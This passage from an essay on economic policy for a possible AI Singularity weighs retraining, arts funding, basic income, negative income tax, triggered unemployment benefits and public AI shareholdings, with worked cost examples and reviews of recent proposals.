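The comparison works best for wealth. A fortune that earns more than the average return keeps pulling ahead, as in Wossnig's simulation, and a tax that only stops the gap from widening leaves it in place. People who made the mistake in Sterman's experiment might think such a tax had solved the problem. Wages are more like sulphur dioxide. A family that gets a basic income two years late has had two very bad years, but each monthly payment then helps as much as it would have without the delay.

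The difference in speed makes gradual tightening less attractive for AI than for climate change. Wigley and his co-authors could assume that power stations would wear out and engineers would invent replacements during the decades of waiting. A five-year AI transition would be over before a government had finished phasing in a new tax. Yet climate change was easy to ignore because it was slow, whereas a sudden collapse in pay might push governments to decide quickly, as the pandemic did in 2020.

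However, greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable for a Singularity than it ever was for climate change. By 1990 physicists had understood for almost a century why carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they had measured its rise in the air for more than thirty years. They knew to expect warming but were unsure how much. Nobody has comparable evidence that a Singularity is coming. New evidence could therefore change the right policy completely, though waiting for it helps only if it comes in time.

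In DICE, people today pay to protect later generations who will probably be better off. Nordhaus's point about these richer descendants is also stronger for AI, except that most of the people who lose their wages in a Singularity are already alive, and many would be poor before the growth arrived.

International politics helped delay climate action. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. A government can introduce a basic income on its own, but a slowdown in AI is much closer to climate policy, because a country that holds back can lose business to one that doesn't. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more hopeful precedent. Governments agreed to it only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, partly because a few companies made most of the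 chemicals and expected to sell the substitutes. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI as well, but they have no substitute to sell.

Bauer and Wagner point out that the United States leads in chip design and China in solar power, wind power and electric cars, and that each country subsidises or protects the industry in which it is behind. This rivalry has made clean energy, the remedy for climate change, cheaper for everyone, but in AI it speeds up the automation that workers may need protection from.

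The solar example is therefore only a partial guide. Germany's early purchases made later ones cheaper, but paying a basic income in 2027 would not make it cheaper to pay one in 2035. The supporting systems, such as a register of everyone entitled to payments and a tested way to reach people without bank accounts, do get cheaper or quicker with practice. The climate record gives governments good reason to start early on things that take years to build and on claims to wealth that grow with time, but much less reason to begin full payments before anyone has lost wages.

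## Measures that pay off even if the Singularity never comes

Some policies would help workers during a transition and are also worth having in an ordinary economy. A no-regret measure is a policy whose benefits cover its costs even if the Singularity never comes. Rubin's rule of "beneficial precaution", drawn from climate policy, is slightly looser: a measure that would soften the crisis can be acceptable even if it would do minor harm if no crisis came.

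Rubin uses "Singularity" to mean the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. If a country is unprepared, he expects inequality to grow exponentially and much of the workforce to become unemployable, and he thinks the upheaval would almost certainly destroy democracy. He recommends retraining unemployed people for service jobs, spending more on the arts and other self-fulfilling pursuits, and changing education to prepare people for leisure as well as work.

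### How side benefits change the decision

In the earlier worked example, a policy cost 1 and the possible loss was 20. At a 10% chance of the transition, waiting was cheaper if a late response could still prevent more than 55% of the loss. Suppose the policy also does 0.8 worth of good in ordinary times, so that its net cost is only 0.2. Waiting is then cheaper only if a late response can prevent more than 91% of the loss. (This assumes that a late policy would have the same side benefits. If it had none, the threshold would be 95%.)

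The table gives the recoverable share above which waiting is cheaper.

| Net cost of the policy | 2% chance of the transition | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any value | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0 | never cheaper | never cheaper | never cheaper |

Side benefits also make agreement on the odds less important. The two officials in the earlier example agreed that a late response could prevent 70% of the loss, but one put the chance of a transition at 2% and the other at 30%. If side benefits bring the net cost of acting early below about 0.12, both officials should act early. This makes Rubin's rule attractive to lawmakers who cannot tell which experts are right.

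The Carnegie Endowment (2026) took a similar approach to the dispute over AI and jobs. It sorted the participants into three camps and looked for policies that would suit all of them. The alarmed camp fears that AI will replace whole jobs and that competition from AI-first companies will speed up layoffs. The patient camp expects unreliable models and slow-moving organisations to hold back adoption. The excited camp expects higher productivity to create many new jobs in people-centred work.

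### Retraining

Retraining has a mixed record in randomised trials. Between 2011 and 2013, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned more than 30,000 American jobseekers in 28 areas to three groups. The first could use only basic services such as job listings, the second could also get help from a counsellor, and the third could get money for training as well. Counselling raised earnings, but the offer of training money did not raise them further in the first 30 months, possibly because many people in the other groups found training elsewhere.

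Programmes that prepare people for a particular local industry have done better. In a trial called WorkAdvance, organisations in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma screened applicants, trained them for industries with vacancies and helped them find jobs. In 2022 the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed this trial and similar ones, and found that the programmes raised earnings by at least a tenth and in some cases by about a third. But the WorkAdvance organisations accepted only about one applicant in five, so the same training might do less for everyone else. The best results came from a course in computer support, work that AI can increasingly do.

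Most people in these trials had low incomes, whereas AI may displace experienced office workers. The closest evidence is a 2005 study of laid-off workers in Washington State by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, who estimated that a year at a community college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women, mainly because of technical courses. The workers chose whether to enrol, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

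Good retraining can pay for itself in an ordinary economy, but its value as protection against a Singularity is limited because it pays least if one occurs. Suppose a course costs $12,000, including lost pay, and raises a worker's earnings by $3,000 a year. The worker would recover the full cost in four years, but only half of it if AI took over the new job after two.

Rubin's choice of service work makes sense if it means jobs such as caring for the elderly, which will probably be harder to automate than office work. The United States already employs about four million home health and personal care aides, and its ageing population will need more. But these aides' median pay was only about $35,000 in 2024, and it could fall if millions of former office workers competed for the same jobs.

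Scale is another problem for retraining. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) uses records from the main federal workforce programme to study an economy with a limited capacity to adjust to AI. If AI displaced ten million office workers over five years, two million a year would need new occupations, about seven times as many as Trade Adjustment Assistance certified in 2010, its busiest year since 1980. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counts a "right to retraining" among the promising policies emerging in American states, but such a right would not by itself create places on good courses.

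*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) suggests that some policies could also reduce excess automation. In its model, a company that replaces workers keeps all the savings, but those workers then spend less, which reduces sales at other companies too. Each company therefore automates more than is good for companies as a group. Retraining partly corrects this, but a basic income does not, because it leaves each company's incentive to automate unchanged. Only a tax on automation corrects it fully. This result concerns only excess automation, so it is not an argument against a basic income as a way to support people.

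### The arts and education for leisure

Arts funding easily meets Rubin's condition of minor harm. The US National Endowment for the Arts had a budget of about $207 million in 2024, so doubling it would have cost each American about 60 cents. Its benefits are harder to establish. From 2022, Ireland paid €325 a week for three years to 2,000 artists chosen at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. Alma Economics, a consultancy working for the government, estimated that each euro of net cost produced €1.39 in benefits to society. Most of this was the money value it assigned to the artists' improved wellbeing, so the estimate depends largely on how reliable that valuation is.

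The Irish scheme supported people who had already chosen to be artists, and a laid-off bookkeeper might not want to become one. It also helped only a few thousand people. Money for choirs, workshops and sports clubs would reach many more, and could give people company and something to do after they lose a job, though it would not replace their wages.

Free time does not automatically become enjoyable leisure. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed during the Depression, sociologists found that the villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had more time and the library had stopped charging. During the American recession of 2008–09, people spent about half of their lost working hours on leisure, mostly sleep and television. Retired people usually do better, but they have a secure income, and nobody expects them to look for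 work.

In a refugee camp in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested whether work has value beyond its pay. They gave some people a weekly payment, others a simple job with the same pay, and a third group neither. The job improved wellbeing much more than the money alone, and two thirds of the people who had it were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees had almost nothing else to do, so the result may not hold for people in a rich city. Still, it suggests that replacing wages solves only part of the problem of job loss. According to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), economists who forecast job losses from AI rarely study the value of work beyond pay.

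Few studies have tested whether schools can teach people to live well without work. In a randomised trial in Houston that covered 42 schools and more than 10,000 pupils, extra arts education reduced disciplinary problems and improved writing scores. These benefits make arts education a good candidate for a no-regret measure, but the trial did not measure how the pupils spend their time as adults. School reform is also slow. If a five-year transition began in 2030, it would be over before a child who starts school in 2027 leaves around 2040. Evening classes for adults could begin much sooner.

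### A basic income as insurance

In *Planning for Mass Unemployment*, the philosopher Aaron James defends a much larger measure, a "precautionary basic income." He argues that mass unemployment caused by technology is a credible danger, that it would be terrible, and that the basic income is relatively cheap. Many people already agree that society would have to pay one if the jobs disappeared. James wants governments to start before that becomes likely, much as people buy a fire extinguisher before they have a fire.

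The policy might cost nothing in the long run, but James does not rely on this. If it slowed growth, he thinks rich countries should accept the loss, because extra output adds less and less to happiness, people give up their time to produce it, and security for poorer people is worth more than further growth. His proposal may therefore fail the no-regret test, at least if one measures benefits by output, though someone who shares his view of security could think it passes.

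A small basic income is affordable, but it would replace very little of a lost salary. Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost about $342 billion, or 1.1% of output. If each dollar of tax destroys 30 cents' worth of other activity (the invented figure used earlier), the real loss would be about 0.3% of output a year, compared with 5% for a poverty-line payment. The small payment would be useful as insurance mainly because it would set up a working payment system that a later government could expand.

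The fire extinguisher comparison therefore supports setting up the payment system in advance more than it supports starting the payments. A household buys an extinguisher once, and needs it before the fire because there will be no time to order one. A basic income costs money every year, and a government with a complete register could start paying it within weeks. James could reply that a later government might refuse to start, but his argument would then depend partly on politics.

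Critics also worry that recipients will stop working. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, on the politician Andrew Yang's plan for a basic income, says decades of research have found little effect on motivation to work. It also cites early results from Stockton, California, which gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years. Larger trials have found a modest reduction in work. From four US trials of guaranteed incomes between 1968 and 1982, the economist Philip Robins calculated that husbands worked about two weeks less a year, and wives and single mothers about three weeks less. In a trial that began in 2020, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a control group, and their employment rate was two percentage points lower.

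None of these trials raised taxes across a whole country to pay for the transfers, so they cannot show the full effect on work. But the objection applies mainly to payments made before the transition. Growiec and colleagues accept that a basic income may reduce the supply of labour, but they think some form of it may become necessary once machines do nearly all the work.

James's argument is weakest on probability, since a "credible" danger could have a 1% chance or a 20% chance. In the worked example, acting early is cheaper if the chance of the transition is above

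C / [C + (1 − r)L]

When the policy costs 1 and the loss is 20, the break-even probability is about 9% if a late response can prevent half the loss, and 20% if it can prevent four fifths. If the loss is 100, the figures fall to 2% and about 5%. James can justify acting on a small probability by assuming a large enough loss, but the same argument applies to other catastrophes, and a government cannot insure fully against them all. A basic income has an advantage over more specialised precautions because it would also help during a pandemic or an ordinary recession.

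The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* questions the need for a basic income when unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states. Spending on unemployment insurance rises when people lose their jobs and falls when they find new ones, so a false alarm costs little. Better benefit offices and broader eligibility would help in any recession, which makes them clear no-regret measures. But unemployment insurance would not cover long-term losses, because most states normally pay for no more than 26 weeks. The Argument cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on telephone operators whose exchanges became automatic. Ten years later, those women were more likely than others to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work.

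### Policies tested on thousands of simulated futures

Researchers can compare many policies across a wide range of futures instead of judging one measure at a time. *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2025), tested 81 combinations of incentives for and against automation in thousands of simulated economies. The simulations varied how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how strongly tasks depend on one another. Sytsma recorded how much income and inequality grew in each future. He also calculated each combination's regret (how far it fell short of the best choice for that future) and its robustness (how often it reached a given goal).

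Horizontal automation gives machines tasks that people now do, while vertical automation makes machines better at tasks they already do. A warehouse automates horizontally when it replaces its packers with robots, and vertically when it replaces those robots with faster ones. In the model, all of the best-performing policy combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Sytsma suggests combining these incentives with moderate limits on horizontal automation, particularly if a country wants to at least maintain its historical growth while managing inequality.

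The result fits Korinek and Suh's account of wages, in which better machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer and so more valuable. It has the same limit, because after full automation no human tasks remain and all further automation is vertical. The policy may therefore work in most of the simulated futures but fail under full automation, the future people fear most.

A policy's robustness in the simulations equals its real-world chance of success only if the simulations represent the possible futures in the right proportions, and nobody knows those proportions. The 81 combinations include only incentives for and against automation, so the study cannot show whether a basic income or retraining would do better. A tax office would also struggle to tell the two kinds of automation apart when a company buys software that both speeds up existing machines and replaces clerks. Sytsma recommends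 developing ways to measure the difference.

Limits on horizontal automation are not clearly a no-regret measure either. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated what a country would lose by forgoing autonomous AI until 2045. To justify the loss, benefits outside the model, such as safety or a fairer distribution of income, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times today's annual output (roughly $38–90 trillion for the United States), depending on how much people dislike risk. Moderate limits would cost far less than forgoing autonomous AI altogether, but they would probably still cost something.

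### Google DeepMind's case for a negative income tax

Google DeepMind's research paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 labour, welfare and tax policies under conditions that range from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human work. An automated system of AI agents carried out the evaluation. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

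A negative income tax with a guarantee of G and a withdrawal rate of t pays G − ty to someone who earns y, until the payment reaches zero. Milton Friedman made the idea famous in 1962. With a guarantee of $16,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, a person who earns $10,000 receives $11,000, and payments stop at earnings of $32,000. The table, which leaves out other taxes and benefits, shows how this would protect single people if wages fell by 64%, as in Korinek and Suh's fast scenario.

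| Earnings before the fall | Total income before | Total income after | Loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $26,000 | $19,600 | 25% |
| $30,000 | $31,000 | $21,400 | 31% |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $26,800 | 55% |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $36,000 | 64% |

This policy suits an uncertain future because payments rise automatically when wages fall, and nobody has to prove that AI was the cause. It protects low-paid workers well but does little for someone with a mortgage based on a $100,000 salary. It would also cost money in ordinary times, because many people who already earn little would receive payments. Losing 50 cents of support for each extra dollar earned would discourage some of them from working.

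A policy with the least regret can still have a substantial cost. In its strict form, the least-regret rule picks the option whose worst mistake is smallest. In the worked example, acting early for nothing wastes 1, while waiting when the transition comes loses 20 times the share of harm that a late response cannot prevent. A government that follows the rule should therefore act early unless a late response can prevent more than 95% of the loss. The same choice is right for a government that thinks the transition has a 50% chance of happening. In this case, a government that follows the rule acts as if a remote danger had a 50% chance of happening, even though the rule doesn't require it to estimate a probability.

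AI evaluators can compare far more combinations of policy and scenario than a committee could, and the best models are accurate on existing programmes. On PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which tests calculations of taxes and benefits for 100 households, the top model got 95.0% of the American answers exactly right in September. A model's score for a negative income tax in an economy without human work can't be checked in this way, because nobody has seen such an economy. Several agents may also agree because they were trained on the same economists' work, in which case their agreement is little more than a summary of published opinion. A panel of people with different politics would share some of these faults, though its members could at least be asked to defend their judgements in public.

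Google DeepMind also has an interest in the outcome, because some policies would tax or slow the technology it develops. That does not make its recommendation wrong, but other researchers should repeat the comparison with different models and criteria. In the companion essay, Jacobs and Imas judge eleven policies on welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. A reader who cares most about agency might prefer personal shareholdings to any cash payment.

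### Whether modest measures are enough

Measures that suit every future may be too small for a Singularity. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, calls proposals such as tax-advantaged savings accounts for education an important first step, but argues that major economic transitions have required bolder policies, such as the New Deal and the GI Bill. Savings accounts are also of little use to people who have no wages to put into them. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) considers a future in which AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. In that future, retraining, job matching and help with moving may fail because there are too few jobs.

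The GI Bill is an encouraging example of a bold policy adopted in advance. Roosevelt signed it in June 1944, more than a year before the Second World War ended, partly because officials feared mass unemployment when the soldiers came home. Nearly eight million veterans used it for education or training. But Roosevelt had two advantages that a government preparing for a Singularity lacks. Everyone knew that the soldiers would return, and most voters thought the country owed them something.

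Governments can expand some modest measures quickly once they are in place. Raising the guarantee in a negative income tax or extending unemployment benefits takes much less time than building either system, and a law could set the conditions for these changes in advance. Arts funding and retraining are harder to expand quickly because they need teachers and buildings, and retraining also needs jobs for people who complete it.

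Suppose a government adopts every cheap measure it can find, and together they would prevent a tenth of the loss in the worked example, reducing it from 20 to 18. At a 10% chance of the transition, waiting to adopt the expensive policy is then cheaper than adopting it early if a late response can prevent more than 50% of the remaining loss, down from 55% without the cheap measures. The cheap measures were worth adopting, but the government still faces nearly the same decision about the expensive policy.

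## Policies prepared now and switched on later

A government that has adopted every cheap measure it can find still has to decide about the expensive ones. It could decide in advance by passing a law that, for example, starts a basic income automatically if the transition begins. Such a law needs a trigger, a preset condition that switches a prepared policy on or off.

### How a trigger works

Since 1970, American unemployment insurance has included a programme called Extended Benefits, which starts without a vote when unemployment in a state is high. It gives people who have used up their normal weeks of benefit up to 13 more, or 20 in some states. In the basic version, the extra weeks begin when the share of insured workers claiming benefits, averaged over 13 weeks, reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. They end when the state no longer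 meets the conditions. The state and the federal government normally split the cost.

Every conditional policy needs an indicator, a threshold, a response that starts without a new vote, a source of money and a rule for ending it. The ending rule is easy to get wrong. One American programme pays extra weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment is higher than in previous years. If unemployment jumps and stays high, after two years it no longer counts as higher, and the extra weeks stop. By late summer 2012 hardly any state still qualified, although about 8% of American workers were unemployed. In a Singularity the jobs would not come back, so a rule like this would end the payments just as people found that they needed them permanently. Anthropic (2026) adds that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

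### What readiness is worth

Before a trigger can work, a government has to draft the law, build the register, replace its old benefit computers and collect better data. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a brief from a research group on AI governance, recommends such preparation, including plans for a rapid response and an assistance programme that could grow with the number of displaced workers.

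In the earlier worked example, the policy costs 1, the possible loss is 20 and the chance of a transition is 10%. If an unprepared government can prevent only 30% of the loss, waiting costs 0.1 × (1 + 14), or 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for acting at once. If spending 0.1 on preparation raises the preventable share to 70%, waiting costs 0.1 × (1 + 6), or 0.7 on average. Adding the cost of preparation brings the total to 0.8, so preparing and then waiting is the cheapest of the three options.

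| Probability of the transition | Act at once | Wait unprepared | Prepare, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 4.50 | 2.20 |

Preparing a policy for later costs least when the probability is between about 1% and 13%. Above that range, the government should start the policy now. It should also do so at 10% if preparation would cost more than 0.3.

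These figures assume a perfect trigger. If it failed to fire in a quarter of transitions, and the government then did no better than an unprepared one, the expected cost at 10% would rise from 0.8 to 1.0, the same as acting at once. A false alarm is a smaller mistake, since it wastes at most the price of the policy, but there are more opportunities for one. At these odds, raising the rate of missed transitions by ten percentage points adds 0.08 to the expected cost, and raising the rate of false alarms by ten points adds 0.09. If the government could stop after spending a quarter of the money, those false alarms would add only about 0.02, and it could use a much more sensitive trigger.

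### Responses tied to the unemployment rate

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a framework in June 2026 that matches American policy to the severity of job losses. It uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all citizens, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers |
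| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly relief for people who have exhausted them or cannot find a first job, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes as candidates |

The accounts come first because they need time to grow, and Anthropic accepts that they would not help anyone who loses a job soon. Benefits would begin as a share of each person's old wage and move towards a common floor as unemployment lasted, because it is hard to justify paying people for years according to what they used to earn. Anthropic also expects some early measures to be withdrawn if the jobs do not return, since a tax credit for keeping staff strengthens the link between income and employment when society may need to loosen it.

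The framework is much less precise than a law would have to be. It does not specify how long unemployment must stay at 10%, or which historical peak marks the third level. American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933, and a government would act very differently depending on which it chose.

Monthly unemployment has reached 10% three times since the Second World War: in 1982–83, for a single month in 2009, and in 2020. Automation was not the main cause in any of these cases. Longer benefits helped each time, but limits on automation would have been a mistake. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) would insure workers against lost income and help them move to other industries if AI raises unemployment only briefly. If joblessness is widespread and lasting, she would guarantee an income and put less emphasis on finding work.

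Several members of Congress have proposed triggers. Kumaresan (2026) reports in *AI Tax Coming?* that Senator Brian Schatz planned an automatic government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Every American recession since the mid-1970s would have met that condition. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) combines his plans for workers with payments from data centres.

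In the most detailed bill, the trigger changes the tax rate instead. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs propose charging large AI companies either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever raises more. Those rates would rise automatically as unemployment rises above 5%. The money would create jobs in construction, infrastructure, and care for children and the elderly. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill gives the indicator as U-4, a version of the unemployment rate that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them.

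In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Casar writes that he would rather build the infrastructure for a job crisis that never comes than fail to prepare for one that does. But the bill's tax would fund few jobs at its starting rates. If AI services earned $200 billion a year (an invented figure) and each public job cost $60,000, a 3% tax would fund 100,000 jobs. If AI displaced two million office workers a year, that would be one job for every twenty of them. The bill might still raise enough, because by then AI revenue would be much larger and the tax rate higher, but its sponsors are relying on both increases.

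### What AI companies stand to gain

Anthropic sells a technology that could cause the job losses, so it has a financial interest in which rules governments adopt. Its framework mentions taxes on AI only at the third level, as options the company is not yet ready to advocate. General taxpayers would pay for most of the earlier measures. Casar's bill, by contrast, would start taxing AI companies at ordinary levels of unemployment.

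The investment accounts raise a more direct conflict. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that existing federal accounts can hold only index funds, and proposes allowing other investments. If the accounts could buy stakes in AI companies, citizens would share in the profits, but the companies would also gain millions of new investors.

Anthropic also wants any limits on the pace of displacement to cover the whole industry, because a firm that slows down alone loses its customers to competitors. That is a sound reason, but a uniform rule can also suit a market leader better than its smaller rivals if complying with it is expensive.

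However, Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share and supports limits that could reduce its own sales. It has pledged $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship programme, together about a dollar for each American. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership, and neither replied. The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, which is investing in AI features, said his firm was willing to pay a 10% token tax. Casar says AI companies are already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections, which is his main reason for acting before they get richer.

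### Insurance for any lost job

Unemployment insurance already responds to job losses without anyone having to prove what caused them, which is The Argument's main case for strengthening it. If Congress had believed Hinton's forecast about radiologists and subsidised them, it would have spent the money on a profession that was about to boom. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours better support for people who lose a job "for any reason".

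AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025), by contrast, proposes a separate fund for workers displaced by AI, including freelancers, with larger contributions from companies that use more AI. The essay concedes that these contributions could discourage small firms from adopting useful tools. Applicants would also have to prove what caused their job loss, which is the problem Leibenluft describes in Trade Adjustment Assistance. A government could charge AI companies for the insurance without restricting the benefits to workers displaced by AI.

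Existing unemployment benefits are limited, however. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in all, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, and Kentucky and Iowa have shortened how long they pay. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 finding that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have been eligible did not apply, often because they found the rules confusing or the forms too complicated. A trigger that doubles how long benefits last would not help people who never receive them.

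One of The Argument's readers argued that if AI had taken all the jobs, unemployment benefits could not end after half a year or depend on weekly applications for work. They also could not require a past job, since that would exclude every student who graduated too late to get one. Without these three conditions, the reader wrote, "we just reinvented UBI". The reader meant this as an objection, but it also describes a practical way to reach a basic income. A law could remove the conditions one at a time as joblessness lasted, using existing offices and payment records. Anthropic's common floor is a step in that direction.

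Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, object that past efforts to cushion such changes did little for the workers concerned and raised costs for everyone else, and that such efforts could leave millions idle. Anthropic cites research finding that longer benefits during the Great Recession of 2007–09 and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. Those extensions were temporary, so they are weaker evidence about permanent ones. Still, the objection has less force against a triggered payment than a standing one, because a triggered payment costs almost nothing while jobs are plentiful.

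Other schemes would cover a loss of pay. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) describes how to protect workers from disruption by AI and what that would cost. The economist Robert Litan has worked on such insurance since 2001, when he and Lori Kletzer proposed that the government pay displaced workers who took a worse-paid job half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after they lost the old job.

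Insurance on those 2001 terms is affordable only if few people claim at once, because the premiums of many members pay for the losses of a few. If a million people a year qualified and received an average of $7,500 in each of two years, it would cost $15 billion a year, or about $94 for each of America's 160 million payroll jobs. If half of those workers lost their jobs and found new ones at 64% less pay, the fall in Korinek and Suh's fast scenario, most would receive the full $10,000 and the cost would be about $800 billion a year.

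The ordinary budget has the same weakness. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, calculates that taxes on labour supply two thirds of federal revenue, so revenue would fall just when the policies were triggered. Employers also fund unemployment insurance through a payroll tax, and a company staffed by AI agents would pay none. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, proposes a dedicated trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that gain most from AI. To cover a Singularity, such a fund would need to hold assets that rise in value when wages collapse.

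### Shares as a hedge

On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes an asset that pays only if machines take most jobs. He would define the event exactly, for instance as a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. A bank would then split each share of a global index fund into two claims, one that entitles its owner to the share if the event happens and one that does so if it doesn't. The share itself backs both claims, so neither owner has to trust an insurer to pay.

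Suppose a share costs $100, and investors put the chance of the event at 5% and expect the share to be worth the same either way. The first claim would cost about $5, so a worker could spend $1,000 on claims to $20,000 worth of shares. Hanson suggests the price would also act as a public forecast. However, the price would also depend on how investors expected the event to affect the share's value. If they thought the share would triple in value after the event, the claim would cost about $14 even though the chance was still 5%.

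Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That covers only one year's pay, so someone who wanted ten years' pay would need about ten times as much cover unless the shares rose a great deal. He admits that he has never persuaded anyone to set up the scheme and that regulations may prevent sales to ordinary workers.

A government can get some of the same protection by owning shares in AI companies. Suppose it buys shares for 100 that will be worth 500 if the transition comes and about 56 if it does not. At a 10% chance of the transition, the shares are worth about 100 on average, so the government makes no profit on average. The price already reflects other investors' expectations about the Singularity, so the government can expect to profit from buying early only if it knows something they don't.

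The shares are still a good hedge, because they pay off in the future where wage taxes have collapsed and people need help. If the government values money three times as much in the early transition as in ordinary times, the shares are worth 200 to it, while 100 in cash is worth only 120. Waiting would weaken the hedge, because once the chance of a transition reached 50%, the same shares would cost about 278, and 100 would buy little more than a third as many.

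This hedge would help most in the first years. If the United States held $1 trillion of AI shares and they rose fivefold, selling them all would nearly cover one year of a poverty-line basic income. Keeping them and paying out 4% of their value each year would give each American only about $585 a year. The shares might also return less than expected during a real Singularity, since competition could pass the gains to customers, or the profits could go to companies that do not exist yet. A broad fund reduces this risk. A government that depended on AI dividends might also be reluctant to regulate or tax the companies that paid them.

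Osmonbekov reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give Americans part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through a one-time 50% tax on the companies, rather than by buying shares. The public would gain whatever happens later, because the tax transfers wealth from the present owners, but those owners would resist it much harder than a purchase at the market price.

### Recessions and false alarms

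An ordinary recession would set off all the unemployment triggers. This is not a problem for benefits, which people need whatever caused their unemployment, but it matters a great deal for a permanent basic income or a tax that slows automation. Under Casar's bill, for example, a banking crisis that raised unemployment would also raise the tax on AI.

Even well-tested indicators are sometimes wrong. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people cash automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year. This trigger had matched every American recession since 1970. It was met again in summer 2024, but no recession followed.

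The law could also require fast economic growth, which would help to distinguish a Singularity from a recession. Output falls in a recession, but in a Singularity it would grow quickly while people lost their jobs. Output also grows during a weak recovery. In 2010 American unemployment averaged 9.6% and the economy grew by almost 3%, so the threshold would have to be higher than that, perhaps 5% a year. A transition could easily begin during a recession, given the research that AI Frontiers cites on how automation bunches in recessions, and it would then not meet the growth condition at first.

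The safest course is to require more evidence for policies that are harder to reverse. A government could lengthen unemployment benefits based on the unemployment rate alone. It could wait to introduce a lasting basic income until output had grown fast for several quarters while employment kept falling, and the longer benefits would support people in the meantime.

### Wages that fall while people keep their jobs

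In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse while everyone still works, so policies triggered by unemployment would never start and unemployment insurance would pay nothing. Anthropic recognises this danger and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them. Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours, but the tax rate would still depend on U-4.

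A policy set to switch on when wages fell 3% in a year would have failed twice in recent years. In the spring of 2020, it would have missed the worst job losses since the Depression, because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the figures that American median weekly earnings were about 10% higher than a year before. It would then have switched on by June 2022, when average hourly pay had fallen 3.6% in a year after inflation, because the prices of petrol, food and other goods had jumped.

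Using tax records to follow the same workers over time would solve the first problem. Solving the second would require a longer period or a larger fall. A negative income tax avoids both problems because it responds to each person's income and needs no national trigger. It suits this hard case better than any of the schemes that depend on unemployment.

### Manipulated figures and suspended laws

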